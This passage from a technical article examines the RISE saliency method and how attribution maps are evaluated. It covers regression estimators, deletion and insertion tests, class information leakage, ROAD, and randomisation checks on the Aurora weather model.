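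The figure of 390 overstates what RISE could gain, because that comparison left out Kernel Banzhaf. At a keep probability of one half, the linear version of Regression MSR starts from a Kernel Banzhaf fit, and its average error was 0.000146. The tree version's average error was 0.000062, about 2.4 times lower. The tested models were also random forests, which trees should imitate well, although the method did almost as well on smaller datasets with neural networks. With few runs, the trees fit poorly and Kernel SHAP was more accurate.

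Trees could suit photographs in which several cells matter only together. If a classifier recognises a dog only when all four cells of its face are visible, a tree can represent that rule with four splits, and about 250 of 4,000 masks would show the whole face.

### Choosing better masks

Petsiuk and colleagues also suggested saving runs by choosing the masks more intelligently. For the Banzhaf value, this helps little without knowing the model. Li and colleagues derive the mask distribution that minimises their bound on the number of runs, and at a keep probability of one half this distribution reduces to the independent coin tosses that RISE already uses.

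Using early scores to guide later sampling can improve the estimate. Liu, Lee and colleagues use a first batch of runs to decide how often to draw masks of each size, then weight the later runs so that they still estimate the same quantity.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt the masks further in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*. Their method, TRACE, draws masks that show a fixed number of regions, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and makes the regions they show more likely to appear in the next round. It searches for one small set of regions that produces a high score rather than estimating each region's average effect. Centred slopes computed from those masks would describe the model under a mask distribution that changed from round to round.

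### Joint fits on shifted masks

Joint regression requires each coefficient to refer to the same place in every run. RISE shifts its grid at random, so "cell 12" covers a different area each time. Keeping the grid in place would meet that requirement but bring back the grid artifacts that the shifts prevent.

An analyst could instead keep the shifts and fit the score to the mask values at 648 fixed points, one cell apart. Neighbouring values are correlated, so separating their effects amplifies the noise somewhat. The points can't be placed much closer together to sharpen the map. With points half a cell apart along a line of latitude, effects of equal strength that alternate in sign cancel in every mask, so no number of runs could reveal them.

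The usual remedy is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. Liu, Lee and colleagues analyse a ridge penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, which gives a unique answer even when there are fewer runs than unknowns. However, it also biases the estimates. In the four-mask example, a penalty weight of 0.1 changes the correct answer of 2 and 0 to about 1.68 and 0.15. For a weather field, a penalty on differences between neighbouring points might work better, since it would smooth the map without pulling broad effects towards zero.

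The number of runs is also a problem. The tests of Kernel Banzhaf in the table above used 20 runs per feature. At that rate, a 7 by 7 grid on a photograph would need 980 runs, but the weather grid would need 12,960. Koprolin and colleagues used at most 1,024 on the weather grid, or about 1.6 per cell. Photographs are therefore easier to start with.

Few of these methods have been tested on images or weather fields. Hatakeyama and colleagues applied the sample-reuse formula to photographs as debiased RISE, and LIME fits a joint regression to superpixels. Li and colleagues tested centring on image data with up to 3,072 separate inputs, but the models were small sets of decision trees and the masks were not smooth. The published tests of Kernel Banzhaf and Regression MSR used tabular data. Koprolin and colleagues applied only the centred slope to Aurora.

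All the regression methods can use saved masks and scores, so trying the alternatives would not require new model runs. An analyst could fit each method to 80% of the runs and check how well it predicts the scores of the other 20%. Comparing maps from two halves of the data would be less informative here, because a heavy penalty can make the maps agree by smoothing away real effects in both.

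## Testing whether a map reflects the model

A map can stay the same with every new set of masks and still describe the model badly. Researchers have no correct map to compare it with, so they test maps indirectly. Most tests alter the input, but one replaces the model's weights with random numbers.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues evaluated RISE mainly with two ranking tests, deletion and insertion, which Sakowicz later reused. Deletion sets pixels to zero, starting with the top-ranked ones. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels changed. If the class probability depends most on the top-ranked pixels, it falls early in deletion, giving a small area, and rises early in insertion, giving a large one.

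Suppose four regions of equal size contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to a probability of 1. Deleting them in that order leaves 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.375. The reverse order gives 0.625. Even a perfect ranking can't bring the area to zero, and the lowest possible value depends on the classifier and the photograph, so scores are comparable only between maps of the same predictions.

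The insertion test starts from a blurred copy to avoid sharp outlines, since the classifier might label an oval patch of photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Blur doesn't work for the deletion test, which uses a plain fill, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

The table gives the 2018 results on ImageNet. Grad-CAM is a gradient method that combines feature maps from a late layer of the network.

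| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Occlusion | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE had the best score in every column, although it used far more runs than LIME or occlusion. Its lead over LIME in deletion on VGG16 was only 0.0034, while its score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 across sets of masks.

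RISE also has an advantage in the deletion test because its masks and the test both replace removed inputs with zeros. Picard and colleagues analyse the two tests for linear models. In such a model, deleting an input xᵢ with weight wᵢ and fill x′ᵢ lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). RISE estimates the same effect, so RISE and the deletion test rank the inputs in the same order if they use the same fill. With weights of 1 and 2 and inputs of 3 and 1, filling with zeros gives effects of 3 and 2. If the fill for the first input is 2 instead, the effects are 1 and 2, and the order reverses.

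### The pointing game

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the hand-drawn box around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues used this test to compare RISE with methods that need access to the network's internals, on two labelled photo datasets, PASCAL VOC and MSCOCO.

| Classifier and photographs | RISE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VOC | 87.33% | 80.00% |
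| VGG16, MSCOCO | 50.71% | 49.60% |
| ResNet50, VOC | 88.94% | 90.60% |
| ResNet50, MSCOCO | 55.58% | 58.4% |

These are good results for a black-box method, but a hit is weak evidence that the map describes the model. The test uses only the location of the map's highest value. Objects are often in the middle of a photograph, so a map that always peaked there would score many hits even if it contained no information about the classifier. And a correct map can miss if the classifier relies on the surroundings, such as the road under a car.

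### RISE in recent comparisons

Several recent benchmarks still include RISE. One of them, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), groups it with occlusion and LIME as a standard perturbation method and defines it by the original, uncentred average.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses RISE as a control. The study paired each of four classifiers with an explanation method suited to its architecture. Three were paired with Grad-CAM, and the fourth, a vision transformer called ViT-Tiny, with attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights from layer to layer. The study then applied RISE to all four, with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. If the classifiers differ under their own methods but not under RISE, the difference probably comes from the explanation methods.

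The table gives deletion scores for maps of defects on silicon wafers and for MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured products. Lower scores are better.

| Classifier | Own method, wafers | RISE, wafers | Own method, products | RISE, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
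| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

RISE did better than every other method on the wafers, and the classifiers had similar scores. Grad-CAM was no better than chance for two of them. Deleting pixels in random order gave 0.498 for ResNet18 and 0.508 for DenseNet121.

RISE's lead on the wafers may depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. When the researchers used a blur instead of zeros, attention rollout's score went from 0.221 to 0.693, and it dropped from first place to third. They ran this check only on the classifiers' own methods, not on RISE.

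On the product photographs, where the classifiers had to separate defective items from good ones, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on deletion for all three networks where the two were compared. Grids of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 did not help consistently, but finer grids need more masks to reach the same accuracy, and the researchers did not vary the number of masks. The dark patches in the masks may also look like defects themselves, so that hiding the real defect would hardly lower the score, but they did not test this. On insertion, RISE did better than Grad-CAM for ResNet18 (0.905 against 0.846) and Swin-Tiny (0.927 against 0.909).

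The product photographs also come with hand-marked defects. Attention rollout on ViT-Tiny overlapped with these marks more than any other map, but it had the worst deletion score of the four classifiers' own methods. A map can therefore agree well with human labels while poorly ranking what the classifier uses.

Gu and colleagues tested RISE on a version of CLIP. For correctly classified photographs, it scored 0.450 for insertion and 0.111 for deletion. That was slightly better than HSIC, another method based on random masks, and clearly better than plain gradients (0.339 and 0.210). A greedy search, which builds up a set of regions step by step, reached 0.668 and 0.046. Its lead is unsurprising, because it chooses regions by their effect on the score, which is close to what the two tests measure.

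A map should also stay much the same when the photograph changes imperceptibly. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) added random noise to each photograph 100 times and made a new map each time. If a pixel was in the top 30%, for example, in enough of these maps, they could guarantee with high confidence that its place there was stable under any change up to a fixed size. Among 12 methods applied to the input pixels, RISE had the largest share of stable pixels. It also did well in a version of the deletion test and at finding the right photograph in a 2 by 2 grid. They concluded that RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network, offered the best balance across these measures.

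The blur in RISE maps probably makes them more stable, but stability alone doesn't show that a map is accurate. When Anani and colleagues applied two gradient methods to the network's last spatial layer, the maps were very stable but highlighted the right photograph no more often than chance.

### Leaks through the shape of the holes

In deletion, the blanked-out region can itself reveal the class. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so deletion blanks out that side, and the position of the hole still shows where the object was. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) calls this *class information leakage*.

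They describe it with *mutual information*, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the pattern of deleted pixels and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how well any classifier can do on the altered images. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. I(C; M) is the information leaked by the shape of the holes. The last term can offset this leak only if the holes are hard to detect. When every deleted pixel has the same recognisable colour, the last term is zero and nothing offsets the leak.

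To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the deletion patterns without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy using patterns from one gradient method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

The leak is most serious in tests that retrain the classifier on the altered images, because the classifier can learn to use the shapes of the removed regions as clues to the class. Petsiuk and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers, although a fixed classifier can still respond to shapes, as in the balloon example. Rong and colleagues list the 2018 tests among those affected, but they measured the leak only for gradient methods, so its size for RISE is unknown.

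Their fix, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the deleted pixels harder to detect. It fills each one with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, once by deleting the most important pixels first and once by deleting the least important first. With a fixed fill and no retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.01. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.58. Retraining no longer made much difference to the rankings, and skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

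Agreement between the two orders doesn't prove that either is right. A method may be good at finding unimportant pixels and poor at finding important ones, as Rong and colleagues acknowledge. Filling from the neighbours can also restore evidence that deletion should remove. Even so, researchers now use ROAD alongside the older tests, as in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

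*Hide&Seek* (2026) proposes drawing the missing values at random from their distribution given the visible ones. If the altered inputs then have the same distribution as real inputs, a network can't distinguish them and the leak disappears. But the derivation treats the choice of visible features as fixed, and with a map, the choice depends on the input. For example, suppose we toss two fair coins, keep one, choosing heads if possible, and toss the other again. The chance of at least one head rises from 75% to 87.5%, even though the new toss follows the correct distribution.

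### Tests that would detect the offset

Deletion gives a centred map and an uncentred one the same score if both rank the pixels in the same order. In the four-region example, the maps (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (280.4, 280.3, 280.2, 280.1) both score 0.375. Insertion and the pointing game have the same limitation.

Hatakeyama and colleagues judged debiased RISE only by eye. Their one table of results is for MC-RISE, their extension with coloured masks, and uses a modified deletion test. The test paints each pixel in the colour the map marks as most damaging, and a lower score is better.

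| Photographs and classifier | LIME | RISE | MC-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 0.1324 | 0.0664 | 0.0270 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet50 | 0.1294 | 0.0627 | 0.0204 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.1146 | 0.1046 | 0.0980 |

The large gains on traffic signs show that the choice of colour matters there. They don't show whether subtracting the offset improved the maps, because LIME and RISE don't involve a choice of colour.

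*Sensitivity-n* uses the values on a map as well as their order, but it can't detect a constant offset. It removes random sets of n pixels and correlates the sum of their map values with the change in the output. A constant offset adds the same amount to every sum of n pixels, so the correlation stays the same. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses sensitivity-n to test maps with positive and negative values.

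*Infidelity*, one of the measures in the benchmark by Gevaert and colleagues, does detect the offset. It multiplies the map by a single scaling factor, uses the result to predict how much the score changes when the input changes, and averages the squared errors. A simplified version removes the four regions one at a time. At a keep probability of one half, their RISE averages are 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55. Even with the best scaling factor, these averages predict falls of about 0.29, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.23, while the actual falls are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The centred slopes predict all four falls exactly.

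An offset also lowers the share of a map's positive values that lies inside the object, which *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* also reports. Suppose an object fills a fifth of a photograph and has a RISE average of 0.550, while the irrelevant background has an average of 0.375. Only 27% of the map's total then lies inside the object. After centring, the share would be close to 100%.

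Regions that cannot affect the output provide a more direct test, because their correct attribution is zero. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes such a setting, DiFull, which places several photographs in a grid and disconnects the network so that only one can influence the score being explained. Occlusion gave almost perfect maps, but RISE maps were noisy. The original RISE average can't be zero in the other photographs, because it includes the mean score everywhere. A centred map should average about zero there, except near the border with the relevant photograph. Running both estimators on the same masks would show how much of the noise centring removes.

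The signs of a map's values need a separate test. In one of Hatakeyama and colleagues' photographs, a necktie had a negative value for the class "suit". Hiding the necktie should therefore raise the probability of "suit" on average over new random masks. Hiding only the necktie in the intact photograph would be a different test, because a region's effect can change sign depending on what else is visible.

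Repeating the map with new masks is enough to expose the offset in weather forecasts. In the North Atlantic temperature forecast, the offset alone would add noise of roughly 5 K to a RISE average made with 1,024 smooth masks. If the real effects varied by half a kelvin across the map, two of these RISE maps made with different masks would have a correlation below 0.01, whereas the centred maps of Aurora have an average correlation of 0.68.

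### Aurora with random weights

Koprolin and colleagues tested the centred slope with a check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The check replaces a model's learned weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the model learned. Some gradient methods fail this check because their maps mostly trace edges in the input.

Koprolin and colleagues used three forecasts: humidity over the Alps, temperature over the North Atlantic and humidity over the tropical Pacific. They tested each method on every forecast with five sets of random weights, giving 15 runs per method. The maps from RISE, Integrated Gradients and ViT-CX collapsed to an almost constant field in all 15 runs, while those from plain gradients collapsed in 10. The RISE maps kept about 0.006% of their original variation, measured as spatial energy. They also randomised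 the network in stages, from the output back towards the input. The maps lost their structure gradually and collapsed completely only when the randomisation reached the layers that read the input.

Passing this check is a modest result for RISE, because the method uses only the model's scores. If a randomised model gives nearly the same score for every mask, the covariance between mask and score is close to zero, and so is the centred slope. The original RISE average could have failed the check in this case, because a constant nonzero score still produces blobs from uneven masks.

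Passing this check shows that the map depends on the trained weights, but not that it describes their effect correctly. A map with every sign reversed would also pass. Gevaert and colleagues left the check out of their benchmark because it gives only a pass or a fail, not a measure of quality.

### The humidity forecast over Zurich

The Zurich case instead offers agreement between two methods as evidence. RISE highlighted regions similar to those highlighted by Integrated Gradients. Koprolin and colleagues compared the maps by eye and give no figure for how closely they agree.

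The analyst in the example then forecasts further ahead by feeding Aurora's forecasts back into the model, six hours at a time. In the maps for later forecasts, the first patches weaken and stronger ones appear upwind, over western France and northern Spain. These later maps come from Integrated Gradients alone, because the adapter doesn't offer RISE for multi-step forecasts, where each mask would need a full sequence of model runs. RISE therefore supports the first map but wasn't used to check the shift upwind.

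Koprolin and colleagues call their checks necessary, but say that passing them does not show that a map is scientifically valid. The checks cover nine variants of a few forecasts, mostly with one setting per method, and they describe the results as preliminary evidence about the implementation. They leave robustness to input changes, as well as other variables, locations and settings, to later work.

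The checks on Aurora do not include a deletion test. A small one would need only one extra forecast, with the temperatures southeast of Zurich smoothed and all other inputs unchanged.
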